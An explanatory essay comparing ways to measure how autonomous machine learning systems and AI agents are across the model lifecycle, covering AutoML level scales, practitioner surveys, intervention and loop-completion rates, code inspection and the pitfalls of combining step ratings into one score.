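| Mac Hack, late 1960s | About 50 rules of thumb from chess experts | Chose moves with the help of those rules |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | A database of openings, knowledge of endgames, and adjustments by grandmasters between games | Chose moves, with much more computing power |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | The rules of the game and a learning method | Learned which positions and moves are good by playing against itself |
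| MuZero, 2019 | A learning method and feedback from each game | Also learned how the game responds to its moves |

The chess programs Mac Hack, Deep Blue, AlphaZero and MuZero all chose their own moves, so a scale based only on what happens during a game would put all four near the top. They differ in where their knowledge of chess came from. People supplied nearly all of Mac Hack's, whereas AlphaZero got its knowledge from its own games, which makes it a good example of autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense.

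Chess is unusually well suited to automated learning because its rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. A program can therefore produce both its training examples and their correct labels by playing against itself, which makes data collection and labelling part of the training run. A spam filter cannot find out by playing against itself whether a user wants a particular newsletter. Khuat and colleagues caution that automation in chess is far ahead of automation across a whole machine learning project.

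The task also stayed narrow. AlphaZero needed hardly any human knowledge of chess, but people chose the game and therefore what counted as success. MuZero can learn a variety of games with different rules, though people still decide which ones. Khuat and colleagues compare AlphaZero to an AutoML system that could handle every phase of a machine learning project except formulating the problem and understanding the context, which they expect to be the last phase that needs people. A program can therefore be almost fully autonomous in learning a task even if people choose the task and the program can do nothing else.

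### Eight axes instead of one line

Range of tasks, independence while in use and dependence on human knowledge all vary separately in the chess example, and a single scale would have to merge them. Porter and colleagues designed INSYTE to keep such characteristics apart. Somebody who wants to classify a system rates it from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, in four pairs:

- **System design:** underspecification (how far the system works without explicit instructions) and adaptiveness (how well it copes with uncertainty and change).
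- **Functionality:** breadth (how many types of task it performs) and depth (how complex they are).
- **Operating environment:** diversity (how many kinds of things it has to deal with) and dynamism (how much and how fast they change).
- **Operational independence:** independence from human intervention and independence from human oversight.

The ratings go on a radar chart with eight axes running out from a centre, and lines between neighbouring ratings form a shape. Two systems with the same level on a conventional scale can have very different shapes. Each axis has six possible ratings, so there are 6⁸ = 1,679,616 combinations.

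The separate axes for intervention and oversight are especially useful because a system may almost never need help while the law still requires somebody to watch it constantly. Such a system would rate high for independence from intervention and low for independence from oversight, whereas a single level for "human involvement" would have to fall somewhere between the two.

Eight ratings still do not give an amount of autonomy. Porter and colleagues define autonomy as the capacity to achieve objectives independently of human operational control, and only the last pair of axes measures that directly. The others describe the system's design, what it can do and where it does it. The area of the shape cannot serve as a total either, because it depends on the order of the axes. For example, a system rated 5 on four axes and 0 on the other four produces a shape with no area when the fives and zeros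 alternate, but a considerable area when the fives are adjacent.

Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried INSYTE on systems that included robotaxis, medical triage tools and an air traffic control system. Porter and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the framework was usable and useful, and they clarified the level descriptions after hearing from the first seven participants. It also matters whether two people would give the same system the same ratings, because the scale uses terms such as "occasional" and "minimal".

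INSYTE's underspecification axis comes closest to measuring autonomy in learning. Porter and colleagues describe independence from an operator as autonomy "downstream", and underspecification as autonomy "upstream", meaning freedom from the continuous input of an engineer. But the axis measures how much of a system's behaviour people specified in advance, not how much work they did. Level 3 includes both systems that learned mostly from labelled data and systems that learned by trial and error in a fully specified environment. A spam filter that learned from thousands of messages labelled by hired workers would therefore be at level 3, and so, it seems, would AlphaZero, which learned chess without human labels.

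## How have lifecycle steps been turned into levels?

The levels for cars and for agents that work on a computer describe a system in use. In late 2020 and early 2021, AutoML researchers proposed two other scales to grade the work of making a model. Karmaker and colleagues gave each tool a single level, which rises as the tool takes over more kinds of work. Wang and colleagues gave each stage of the lifecycle its own level, which comes much closer to an autonomy profile.

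### Seven levels of AutoML

Karmaker and colleagues had two kinds of user in mind. Data scientists understand machine learning but know little about the business at hand, while domain experts, such as doctors or wind turbine engineers, know their field but little about machine learning. Any automation can save data scientists time, but domain experts can use machine learning directly only when software does nearly everything the data scientist used to do. The seven levels follow the progress toward that point, and each level above 0 adds to the one below.

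| Level | What software newly does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; people write the learning algorithm by hand | Code in Python or C++ |
| 1 | Supplies a ready-made learning algorithm | A library containing one type of classifier |
| 2 | Tunes, compares and tests models, separately from training | WEKA |
| 3 | Does the same work in one joint search | AUTO-WEKA |
| 4 | Constructs features, the measurable properties a model takes as input | MLBazaar |
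| 5 | Labels examples and builds the training and test sets | ComposeML, combined with a level 4 tool |
| 6 | Formulates the problem, summarises the results and makes recommendations | None in 2020 |

The examples come from the October 2020 preprint of *AutoML to Date and Beyond*, which had only question marks in the row for level 6. The journal version, published online in October 2021, keeps the levels and adds a scenario for each of the upper ones. At level 4, a wind energy company wants to predict turbine failures from sensor readings that only its engineers understand. The tool constructs features from the readings and can prompt the engineers to judge whether the features make sense. At level 5, a railway company wants to predict engine failures in "inclement" weather, so the tool has to define "inclement" in numbers and find the right examples in old records. At level 6, doctors enter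 their goal, such as identifying patients at risk of epilepsy, and the tool works out what to predict from the hospital's brain recordings.

Some scales from the period cover only model building. The survey *Automated Machine Learning* has three levels, α, β and γ. It puts Auto-WEKA at β, where software generates a whole classification pipeline, and reserves γ for systems that also use experience from earlier tasks to choose a method. A γ-level system can be much more sophisticated than Auto-WEKA without automating any other lifecycle step.

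### A yes or no for each sub-task

Karmaker and colleagues set a tool's level by which of six sub-tasks it automates: training, model comparison, feature construction, labelling, problem formulation and reporting. MLBazaar automates the first three, which puts it at level 4. WEKA, a popular data-mining program, automates only the first two and is at level 2.

The answers do not always determine the level. AUTO-WEKA, an extension of WEKA, has the same six answers but is at level 3, because it chooses the algorithm and its settings jointly. Karmaker and colleagues blur this difference by writing that AUTO-WEKA automates the two sub-tasks "separately" while still assigning it to level 3.

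A more serious problem is that six yes-or-no answers allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and the levels cover only six of them. Levels 2 and 3 share one combination, and the other five levels have one each. A tool with any of the remaining 58 combinations has no level. FeatureTools, which Karmaker and colleagues list as a tool for feature construction, would be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) if it did nothing else. It couldn't be at level 4, which also requires training and comparing models, but level 0 would be wrong too. The preprint avoids this problem at level 5 by listing "ComposeML + Level 4 systems" instead of ComposeML alone. There is also no level for a tool that automates every sub-task except reporting, because problem formulation and reporting are both added at level 6.

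The order makes sense from the domain expert's point of view. If a single sub-task in the chain still needs a data scientist, she has to call one in, however much of the rest is automated. She therefore cares how far back from training the software can go without a gap. The order also roughly follows the difficulty of the work. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) describes an analysis by De Bie and colleagues, who found model building easier to automate because it is less open-ended than other tasks and depends less on domain knowledge. Karmaker and colleagues write that their levels have "no absolute meaning" and are a way to organise tools. The levels work reasonably well as a rough guide for choosing software, but they leave out too much to be a good measure of autonomy in learning.

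Data cleaning does not appear in any of the levels, although Karmaker and colleagues include it among a data scientist's tasks, discuss the considerable progress in automating it and name about a dozen tools. Two tools could therefore share level 4 even if one repairs missing and inconsistent records by itself and the other needs a person to spend weeks on them. Karmaker and colleagues also note that data scientists and software engineers handle deployment, maintenance and monitoring, but a tool could reach level 6 without doing any of these.

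A "yes" also gives little information about how much people still do within a sub-task. MLBazaar gets a "yes" for feature construction whether nobody looks at the features or an engineer must check every one before training starts.

### A level for each stage

Wang and colleagues avoid most of these problems by rating every stage on the same five-level scale.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
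| L0 | A person does the work. |
| L1 | A person chooses the method and its settings, and software carries it out. |
| L2 | Software chooses, and a person approves or changes the choice before anything runs. |
| L3 | Software chooses and carries out the work while reporting on it, and a person can intervene at any time. |
| L4 | Software decides and does everything, with no person in the loop. |

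The important boundary is between L2 and L3. Up to L2, the stage requires a human step, whereas at L3 the work continues unless somebody stops it.

Each of the ten stages can be at any of five levels, so the grid allows 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 profiles. FeatureTools would fit easily, with a high level for feature engineering and L0 elsewhere. The disadvantage is that the grid doesn't rank tools, for the same reason that an autonomy profile doesn't always rank agents. Later schemes have kept numbered levels for parts of the work. For example, *Data Agents* has levels for systems that handle data, and *ZGCM-1* rates each stage separately.

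The ten stages only loosely match the eight lifecycle steps. The last column of the next table shows how many answers each stage received in a survey that Wang and colleagues based on the grid.

| Stage | Nearest of the eight steps | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement gathering and problem formulation | None | 148 |
| Data acquisition and governance | Data source selection, data collection | 116 |
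| Data readiness, preparation and cleaning | Preprocessing | 133 |
| Feature engineering | Preprocessing | 110 |
| Model building and training | Model building, part of evaluation | 117 |
| Model presentation and verification | Evaluation | 82 |
| Model deployment | Deployment | 64 |
| Model runtime monitoring | Improvement | 36 |
| Post-deployment model refinement | Improvement | 32 |
| Decision making and optimisation | Partly execution | 22 |

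### What practitioners wanted in 2020

Wang and colleagues' survey ran for a week in May 2020 at an unnamed multinational IT company. Respondents picked the stages they had worked in, then gave the level of automation they currently used for each stage and the level they would prefer in future. They could see the definitions of all five levels as they answered. Of the 239 people who responded, 217 qualified because they had worked on a data science project, but only 75 of those completed the whole survey.

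Most respondents reported that their current work was at L0. Some used L1 or L2, mainly in technical stages such as feature engineering and model building. Respondents wanted more automation than they had, but not complete automation. On average across the stages, 42% preferred L2, 22% preferred L3, 14% preferred L4, and the remaining 22% preferred L0 or L1. About 64% of preferences were therefore for L0 to L2, the levels at which a person must act before the work can proceed.

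Respondents wanted the most automation in feature engineering, model building and deployment, and less in requirement gathering, model verification and decision making. Full automation was most popular for deployment, though even there it was not the top choice. Wang and colleagues suggest that respondents may have struggled to imagine what automation would look like in requirement gathering and decision making, which people still did almost entirely by hand.

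Preferences also varied by role. Data scientists mostly chose L2 or L3, while domain experts and people in supporting roles often chose L3 or L4. In model building, for example, domain experts preferred full automation, but the engineers who put models into operation preferred L3. The same engineers favoured full automation for deployment, which is a large part of their job, so people did not only want to automate other people's work. People in every role agreed that requirement gathering should stay relatively manual.

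These results are weaker than a sample of 217 people might suggest. Respondents volunteered after seeing a notice in one of five company chat channels about data science, or after hearing from one of the researchers or another contact. People who join such channels may be keener on new tools than their colleagues, or more worried that the tools will replace them, and there is no way to tell which from the survey. Only 31 respondents were domain experts or in non-technical support, so the differences between roles are based on small groups.

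The late stages are worse still. Even for a random sample, the 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* answers is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If half of the respondents prefer a given level, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for requirement gathering, which received 148 answers, and 21 points for decision making, which received 22. Monitoring and refinement, which make up the improvement step, received 68 of the 860 answers, or 8%. The survey therefore provides the least evidence about the steps that matter most for an agent that is supposed to keep learning. The number of answers probably fell partly because fewer people work in those stages. But respondents with experience of many stages also had the longest questionnaire, and some may have given up before the end.

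Wang and colleagues concluded that users' needs don't justify complete automation, and that end-to-end AutoML should always keep a human in the loop. The first conclusion is a fair summary of what this group wanted in 2020, but "always" goes too far. Most respondents had little experience of automation in their own work, and the survey didn't ask for their reasons. Better tools could change their minds if they wanted to approve each step because the tools of 2020 made too many mistakes, but might not if they wanted to stay accountable to a client. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one company may not be typical and that the findings could change as the technology spreads.

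### Surveys since then

No later survey appears to have asked practitioners the same questions about each stage. The closest large survey, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), collected ratings from 1,500 US workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. Its five-level scale runs in the opposite direction, from H1, where an AI agent does the task alone, to H5, where the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. In 47 of the occupations, workers most often chose the middle level, an equal partnership.

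Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts judge how much human involvement each task required. Workers and experts agreed on only 26.9% of tasks, and on 47.5% the workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts considered necessary. Shao and colleagues interpret the workers' answers as what they desire, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete the task effectively, so some of the gap may come from different beliefs about AI rather than different wishes. The survey by Wang and colleagues could not have revealed such a gap because it had no experts to compare against.

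Surveys from 2026 show people giving agents more to do while keeping approval for themselves. *The 2026 AI Engineering Report*, from the investment firm Amplify Partners, found that 89% of teams using agents let them write data, up from 52% a year earlier. eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* reports that in the same survey, which had 1,053 responses, 65% of these teams let agents write data only with a human in the loop, and 25% gave agents full autonomy. It also cites a May 2026 Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. These questions mainly concern autonomy in acting, and a team that lets an agent change a customer's record without approval might still test every new model by hand.

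Probabl's *Which AI agents are data scientists*, a software company's analysis, goes stage by stage but counts downloads instead of asking people. Probabl found 13 agent tools that together covered nearly all of its seven stages. From February to July 2026, downloads grew fastest for tools that help with model training, at about 35% a month, compared with 18% for monitoring and 14% for evaluation. Probabl attributes this to the fact that an agent training a model has a number to improve, but has no number for judging whether a missing value is just noise. The downloads support this explanation only weakly, because the tools for collecting and cleaning data had no downloads to count, as none came as a Python package, and a single kit from Google seems to account for much of the growth in training. Probabl knew of no agent that people could trust with a whole project. It also mentions a new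 survey of how data scientists use agents, which could eventually update the figures from 2020.

### The step before the data

Both scales include problem formulation, which is missing from the list of eight steps. They also continue past the model's output, to a report for the domain expert or a decision based on the prediction. Later accounts have kept the wider scope. The survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), for example, starts the process with business understanding and data acquisition.

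Formulating a problem means turning something people care about into something a model can predict. In *AutoML to Date and Beyond*, a prediction problem has three parts: an outcome, a time window for measuring it, and a lead, which is how far ahead to predict. A company that wants to understand "customer engagement" might decide to predict how many times each customer visits its website (the outcome) during one week (the window). The company cannot tell from the data whether visits are a good measure of engagement.

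Software can list possible prediction problems. Karmaker and colleagues tried this with records of US flights from 2015. They described each problem by an entity, a filter and an aggregate, as in "for each airline (entity), using all flights (no filter), predict the longest arrival delay (aggregate)". Their data include five kinds of entity, such as airline and airport. The basic operators and main attributes they list give 29 possible filters and 36 possible aggregates, so there are 5 × 29 × 36 = 5,220 problems before anyone chooses a cut-off or a window. Combining filters would produce far more.

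The difficulty is finding the few problems worth solving. Predicting how many of an airline's flights will arrive before they depart is a well-formed problem on the flight data, but it makes no sense. Other problems make sense but interest only some users. An airport manager wants to know about delays at her airport, and an airline analyst about delays to his planes. Karmaker and colleagues propose four criteria for sorting the problems: whether the problem is valid, whether this user would care about it, whether solving it would help the business, and whether there are enough examples to train on. Software can count the examples, but Karmaker and colleagues think the best way to judge business value is probably to ask an experienced domain expert.

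Kalyan Veeramachaneni, one of the paper's authors, made the same distinction in an MIT News *3 Questions* interview. He thought software could generate candidate problems for an expert to choose from, but said of formulating the problem, "That problem is refusing to be automated." His example was a researcher who has data on past grant proposals and wants more funding. Somebody still has to work out which prediction would help and what the researcher would do differently after seeing it.

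That assessment predates capable language models. Karmaker and colleagues had suggested that a level 6 tool might extract the details of a problem through a dialogue with the user, and a language model can now hold such a conversation. It is therefore less plausible that the whole step requires a data scientist, although it still requires someone with a goal.

### Is an agent without its own problem nearly autonomous?

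Khuat and colleagues' comparison with AlphaZero suggests that an agent would be almost fully autonomous if it could do everything in the lifecycle except formulate the problem. This is reasonable, since an analyst who forecasts flight delays without help is working autonomously even if a manager chose the topic. Kühl and colleagues' proposed continuum also takes the task as given. And choosing the problem may take only an afternoon, after which the agent could work for years.

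Nearly everything the agent does depends on how people set up the problem. Karmaker and colleagues cite practitioners at Facebook who teach that the right set-up often matters more than the choice of algorithm, and that a few hours spent on it can save weeks of work. They give the example of a company that wants to predict how much people enjoy its app but predicts the number of sessions per week instead. An agent given only the second problem could make its predictions more accurate without discovering that some users keep reopening the app because it crashes.

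The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. One is choosing a goal, such as a more enjoyable app, and the other is translating that goal into a prediction problem, such as predicting sessions per week. Even at level 6, the doctors supply the goal and only the translation is automatic. An agent that needs people only to supply the goal has nearly full autonomy in learning, because it can do all the work the goal requires. An agent that also needs people for the translation is missing something more important, though how important depends on how often the translation has to be redone.

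How often people have to translate a goal into a learning problem depends on the task. In chess they only have to do it once, because the rules that define a win don't change. For a spam filter, they might have to do it again every few months. When a new kind of message appears, such as a sales pitch that a language model has written to sound like a letter from an old friend, somebody has to decide whether it counts as junk before the filter can learn to catch it. Even if the filter collects data, trains, tests and deploys by itself, it will keep needing people to make these decisions in order to improve. An autonomy profile should therefore have two more entries before data source selection, one for setting the goal and one for translating it into a problem. The second should record how often people have to repeat the work.

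## How can human involvement be measured in numbers?

An autonomy profile with entries such as "low" and "high" depends on the judgement of whoever fills it in. Numbers would make profiles easier to check and compare, but only if everyone counts the same things. For example, the weekly human work on a spam filter could add up to fifteen minutes or nearly sixty hours, depending on whose work is counted.

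### What to count

Suppose a spam filter retrains itself every week. If an engineer has to approve each new model, her approval is a required human step. If she only watches the retraining on a dashboard, she is present, but the retraining would continue without her. If she may step in whenever she likes but hasn't looked for a month, her involvement is only permitted.

Khuat and colleagues write that AutoML should remove "the necessity for human engagement, not the option". They add that a tool whose workings are hidden can perform worse, because users cannot tell where to add what they know. A measure that counted all human involvement would rate such a tool as more autonomous than one that lets experts contribute, even if both can run without them. A step's degree of autonomy should therefore depend only on the involvement it requires, and optional involvement should be recorded separately.

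Required and voluntary involvement can move in opposite directions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users must approve each action by default, but they can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A single count of human actions would therefore combine a drop in required approvals with a rise in voluntary interruptions.

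Some needs for human help become clear only while the agent is working. Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 12% of these stops it needed a password or other access, which only a person could supply. In 35% it offered the user a choice between approaches, and it could perhaps have made some of those choices itself. A log of stops therefore shows how often people took part, which may be more often than the work required.

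It is also better to report one-off work in hours and recurring work in hours per month or year than to combine them in a single total, because their shares of the total depend on the period covered. Suppose somebody spends 10 hours labelling messages before a filter's first training run, and an administrator then spends 15 minutes a week checking new models, or 13 hours a year. The labelling makes up 43% of the human work in the first year (10 of 23 hours) but only 13% over five years (10 of 75 hours).

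The hardest choice is whose work to include. Khuat and colleagues list technicians such as data scientists and software developers, business staff such as project managers and domain experts, regulators and outside auditors, and end users. If the filter has 1,000 users and each spends 30 seconds a day rescuing messages from the junk folder, together they spend about 58 hours a week on it. A company that counts only its own staff would report just the administrator's 15 minutes, and would also leave out the people who labelled a data set before the company bought it. Users don't have to rescue messages, and the filter will run if they don't, but if it learns from their corrections, its accuracy depends on them.

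The number of interventions does not measure how much effort they took. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is good evidence that the agent needed less steering, but a one-word correction and an hour of rewriting each count as one intervention.

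### The intervention rate and the loop-completion rate

A count of interventions is hard to interpret without knowing how much the agent did in between. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of AI agents for chemistry, propose dividing by the number of decisions:

*R*_H = *N*_gate / *N*_decision,

where *N*_gate is the number of mandatory human gates and *N*_decision is the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. A mandatory gate is the same as a required human step. Monitoring, later inspection, an emergency stop and the setting of initial constraints do not count as gates if the agent can otherwise continue. A decision is consequential if it changes something of scientific importance, such as the candidate molecule, the plan, the choice of tool or the point at which to stop. Repairing a syntax error is not enough.

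The same formula would work for a lifecycle step. Suppose each retraining of the spam filter involves ten consequential decisions, such as whether the error rate has risen enough to justify retraining and which messages to train on. If the administrator has to approve one of them, the intervention rate is 1/10 = 0.1.

Li and colleagues pair this with a loop-completion rate. A loop is a cycle in which the agent acts, observes the result and uses it to decide what to do next. For *N* runs, the rate is

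*R* = (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*_N) / *N*,

where *C*ᵢ is 1 if the agent completed the loop in run *i* with no mandatory gate inside it, and 0 otherwise. The filter that needs one approval has a loop-completion rate of 0, however well it does everything else. So does a filter that needs approval for nine decisions out of ten, although its intervention rate is 0.9. A third filter might need no approvals but crash in 12 of its 52 weekly cycles. Its intervention rate would be 0 and its loop-completion rate 40/52, or 77%. Neither number is enough alone, because one describes how often the process needs people and the other how often it gets to the end without them.

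A single required human check can determine an agent's rank. AutoLabs, one of the systems in the survey, writes and corrects instructions for laboratory equipment, but a person must verify them before the equipment runs. Li and colleagues therefore place it at the second of their four levels, for agents that adapt their work using digital evidence, rather than the third, for agents that complete physical experiments. The chemistry agent Coscientist reaches the third level because it has run experiments and used the results without such a check. No system in the survey reached the fourth, which requires an agent to set and revise its own research agenda.

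The intervention rate has a weak point in its denominator, which depends on how finely somebody divides the decisions. If the choice of training messages is split into 21 smaller choices, one for each folder, the filter makes 30 decisions instead of ten. The rate falls from 0.1 to 0.03, though the administrator does as much as before. Two agents' rates are comparable only if their decisions are listed in the same way. The rate also counts every gate equally, whether the person is choosing a file name or releasing a model to a million users.

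Other measures start from how well an agent performs. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define autonomy as the most complex class of task that an agent can complete without help at a chosen success rate:

Autonomy = max{*k* : *SR*(*k*) ≥ *H*},

where *k* is the number of steps in the task, *SR*(*k*) is the agent's success rate on tasks with *k* steps, and *H* is the threshold. If an agent succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 88% of two-step tasks, 81% of three-step tasks and 74% of four-step tasks, its autonomy is 3 when *H* is 80% and 4 when *H* is 70%. This is useful for deciding what to delegate, and the study recommends breaking a task into smaller ones when the agent falls short. But it measures what an agent could do alone, whereas the intervention rate measures what its designers and users let it do alone.

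*Measuring Data Science Automation*, a 2025 survey of evaluation tools, argues that evaluations should take account of human labour as well as the quality of the result. It found that most tests of AI systems for data science cover either an assistant that follows instructions or an agent that works entirely alone, and few cover anything in between. One exception it cites, a 2023 test of general-purpose agents, found a median of 2.4 human corrections per task for commercial models and 5 to 8 for open-source ones. Those models are long out of date, but counting corrections would work equally well today.

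### Inspecting the code

All these rates require somebody to run the agent and watch it, which can be expensive and sometimes risky. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried reading the agent's code instead. They inspected only the software around the language model, which passes the model's output to tools, other agents and users.

They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and rated five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two attributes, the actions an agent can take and the environment it can affect, concern its possible impact. The other three concern oversight and cover how freely agents can interact with one another, how people stay in the loop, and how easily people can see what the system is doing. The rating for people in the loop is the most relevant to required human steps. AutoGen has a setting that determines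 whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when it is about to finish, or never.

Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen. In seven of them, the consensus was that agents never consult the user. The researchers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64. Kappa compares the observed agreement *P* with the agreement *P*ₑ that chance would produce:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

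Kappa measures agreement between raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance alone would produce agreement a third of the time, a kappa of 0.64 would mean that raters agreed in about 76% of cases. Kappa was 0.65 for people in the loop and 0.67 for the interaction between agents, but only 0.47 for visibility and 0.30 for actions. Actions were hard to rate because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks.

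A setting in the code does not always show whether a person is required. An agent set to ask after every step may continue by itself after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. A system can also contain one agent that talks to the user and several that never do, as Cihon and colleagues describe in two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG. They gave Dream Team the highest autonomy rating for human involvement and GraphRAG the lowest. The difference may depend on whether the person supplies the main input or is only a fallback, but the example shows that one rating for a whole application can leave out a lot.

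Code inspection could also cover parts of the lifecycle outside execution. If a company uses scripts to retrain and deploy its models, an inspector could look for a line that makes the script wait for approval. The method would work less well for data source selection, since the code may contain the address of a data set but no record of the work somebody did to choose it. It would also miss approvals that company policy requires but no software enforces.

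### Asking the people who did the work

People who have worked with an agent know about decisions that left no trace in its code. Nine contributors rated the AI agents behind the language model ZGCM-1 in 11 categories of work, giving 99 ratings. The scale runs from L1, where people direct the work and AI helps with single steps, to L5, where AI also chooses the research objectives. At L3 the agent manages routine work, but people must approve consequential decisions. At L4 it works independently within objectives and limits that people have set, so required human steps end roughly at the boundary between L3 and L4.

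The table shows how many contributors chose each level, along with the level that the team then assigned by consensus.

| Work | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimentation and monitoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 | L4 |
| Deployment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | L4 |
| Model evaluation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | L3 |
| Operator design (low-level computing routines) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
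| Management of computing resources | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Data acquisition | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Synthetic data generation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | L3 |
| Data cleaning | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Training and inference software | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Learning algorithm design | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | L2 |
| Model architecture design | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | L2 |

No contributor rated either kind of design work above L3, and nearly all rated experimentation and deployment at L4 or higher. The ratings in the middle of the table are less certain. For data acquisition, six contributors chose L4, two chose L2 and one chose L1, but the team assigned L3, which none of the nine had chosen. For model evaluation, seven chose L4, but the team assigned L3.

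*ZGCM-1* describes the assigned levels as consensus judgements informed by the ratings, so they need not match the most popular choice. Raters may have had different parts of the work in mind. For example, downloading a known data set is easier to hand over than finding a new one, but both are data acquisition. The written criteria for each task and level help, but they would not remove this problem unless each category were narrower. All nine raters had also built the system they were rating, so outside raters with access to the same logs would provide a useful check. A kappa for each task would show where the criteria needed work.

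### Measuring the automation of AI research

Companies that develop AI have begun to publish figures on how much their own research depends on people. Measuring this is harder than rating a single tool, because research involves many activities and the balance among them changes. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that full automation of AI research has been so hard to measure that researchers have had to rely on proxies, such as growth in computing power or the length of tasks that AI can complete.

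Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics and argue that no single one is enough. Three of them are close to measures of human involvement:

- Permission lists record which actions AI systems may take without human approval, and which need approval or review. They come closest to a list of required human steps.
- Researcher time allocation uses time-tracking software to show how people divide their hours among activities, including the oversight of AI. It would reveal work that is merely present or permitted, but it raises privacy concerns.
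- Capital share is spending on computing power as a percentage of all research spending. A rise could mean that machines are replacing labour.

Capital share is the easiest of the three to calculate from a company's accounts but the hardest to interpret, because it would also rise if the company bought more chips for a larger training run while its staff worked exactly as before. A permission list gives the rules precisely but does not show how often people approve an action without reading the details. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend looking at several metrics together. If a company used AI in more of its important decisions and defects in AI-generated work also became more common, the two changes together would be more worrying than either alone.

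OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Agents therefore accounted for about three quarters of the total hours (3.1/4.1 ≈ 0.76). But an agent's hour is not equivalent to a researcher's hour, and the ratio would rise if researchers left more agents running on unimportant tasks. The ratio measures agent use and gives little indication of how much human involvement the agents still need.

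Another of OpenAI's figures is closer to an intervention rate. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. So although the agents could do most of the work in a long task, they often did not finish it without help. The figure leaves out failed tasks. It also counts a task with one correction the same as a task with twenty, so it does not distinguish agents that worked well for long stretches between corrections from those that needed constant steering.

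OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Agents produced more in every category in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of their output. This small share is consistent with the low ZGCM-1 ratings for design work.

None of these numbers has a threshold beyond which automation has gone too far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticizes the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose for lacking one, and calls them lagging proxies, meaning that they show a change only after it has happened. It also points out that Anthropic's published figures about its own research do not measure whether staff understand the work. A researcher might approve every change on a permission list, and so count as involved, without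 being able to explain any of them.

### Adding the steps together

If the numbers for each step are combined into a single score, the ranking of two agents can depend on the weight of each step. Suppose each lifecycle step is rated from 0 to 4, with the same meanings as levels L0 to L4 in Wang, Liao and colleagues' grid, so that a person must act in any step rated 2 or below. The invented ratings below describe a driverless car whose manufacturer keeps close control of its model, and a bank's fraud detector that mostly maintains itself but calculates a risk score only for the payments that an investigator selects.

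| Step | Car | Fraud detector |
|---|---|---|
| Data source selection | 0 | 0 |
| Data collection | 3 | 4 |
| Preprocessing | 2 | 3 |
| Model building | 1 | 3 |
| Evaluation | 1 | 2 |
| Deployment | 1 | 3 |
| Execution | 4 | 1 |
| Improvement | 1 | 3 |

A weighted score between 0 and 1 is

*A* = (*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₈*a*₈) / 4,

where *a*ᵢ is the rating for step *i* and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. With equal weights, the car scores 13/32 ≈ 0.41 and the fraud detector 19/32 ≈ 0.59. If execution gets half the weight and the other seven steps share the rest, the car scores

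½ × 4/4 + ½ × 9/28 ≈ 0.66,

and the fraud detector

½ × 1/4 + ½ × 18/28 ≈ 0.45.

The order reverses, and the two agents tie when execution has 30% of the weight.

Using an agent's lowest rating as its overall score avoids the choice of weights and suits the question of whether the whole process can run without people. But people choose the data source for both agents, so both score 0, even though their profiles have little else in common.

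Another difficulty, besides the weights, is that the ratings are ordinal, so they rank the degrees but do not show how far apart they are. Adding the ratings treats the move from 2 to 3 as equal to the move from 3 to 4, even though the first removes a required approval and the second removes only the chance to intervene.

This matters when the car is compared with a third agent. Suppose people choose the data source for a credit-scoring model, and for each later step software proposes and a person approves. Its ratings are one 0 and seven 2s, a total of 14, which is one more than the car's 13. Now suppose somebody considers the removal of a required approval especially important and replaces the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 with 0, 1, 2, 5, 6. The agents and the order of the degrees are the same, but the car's total is now 17, while the credit-scoring model's is still 14.

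Some comparisons hold under any such respacing. With equal weights, the fraud detector always scores higher than the car. In ascending order, its ratings are 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and the car's are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, so the fraud detector's rating is equal or higher in every position. Checking this requires the whole list of ratings, which is a good reason to publish it. *ZGCM-1* similarly warns against treating small differences between average ratings as meaningful, and concludes that a level for each task describes the team's work better than a single level for the whole.

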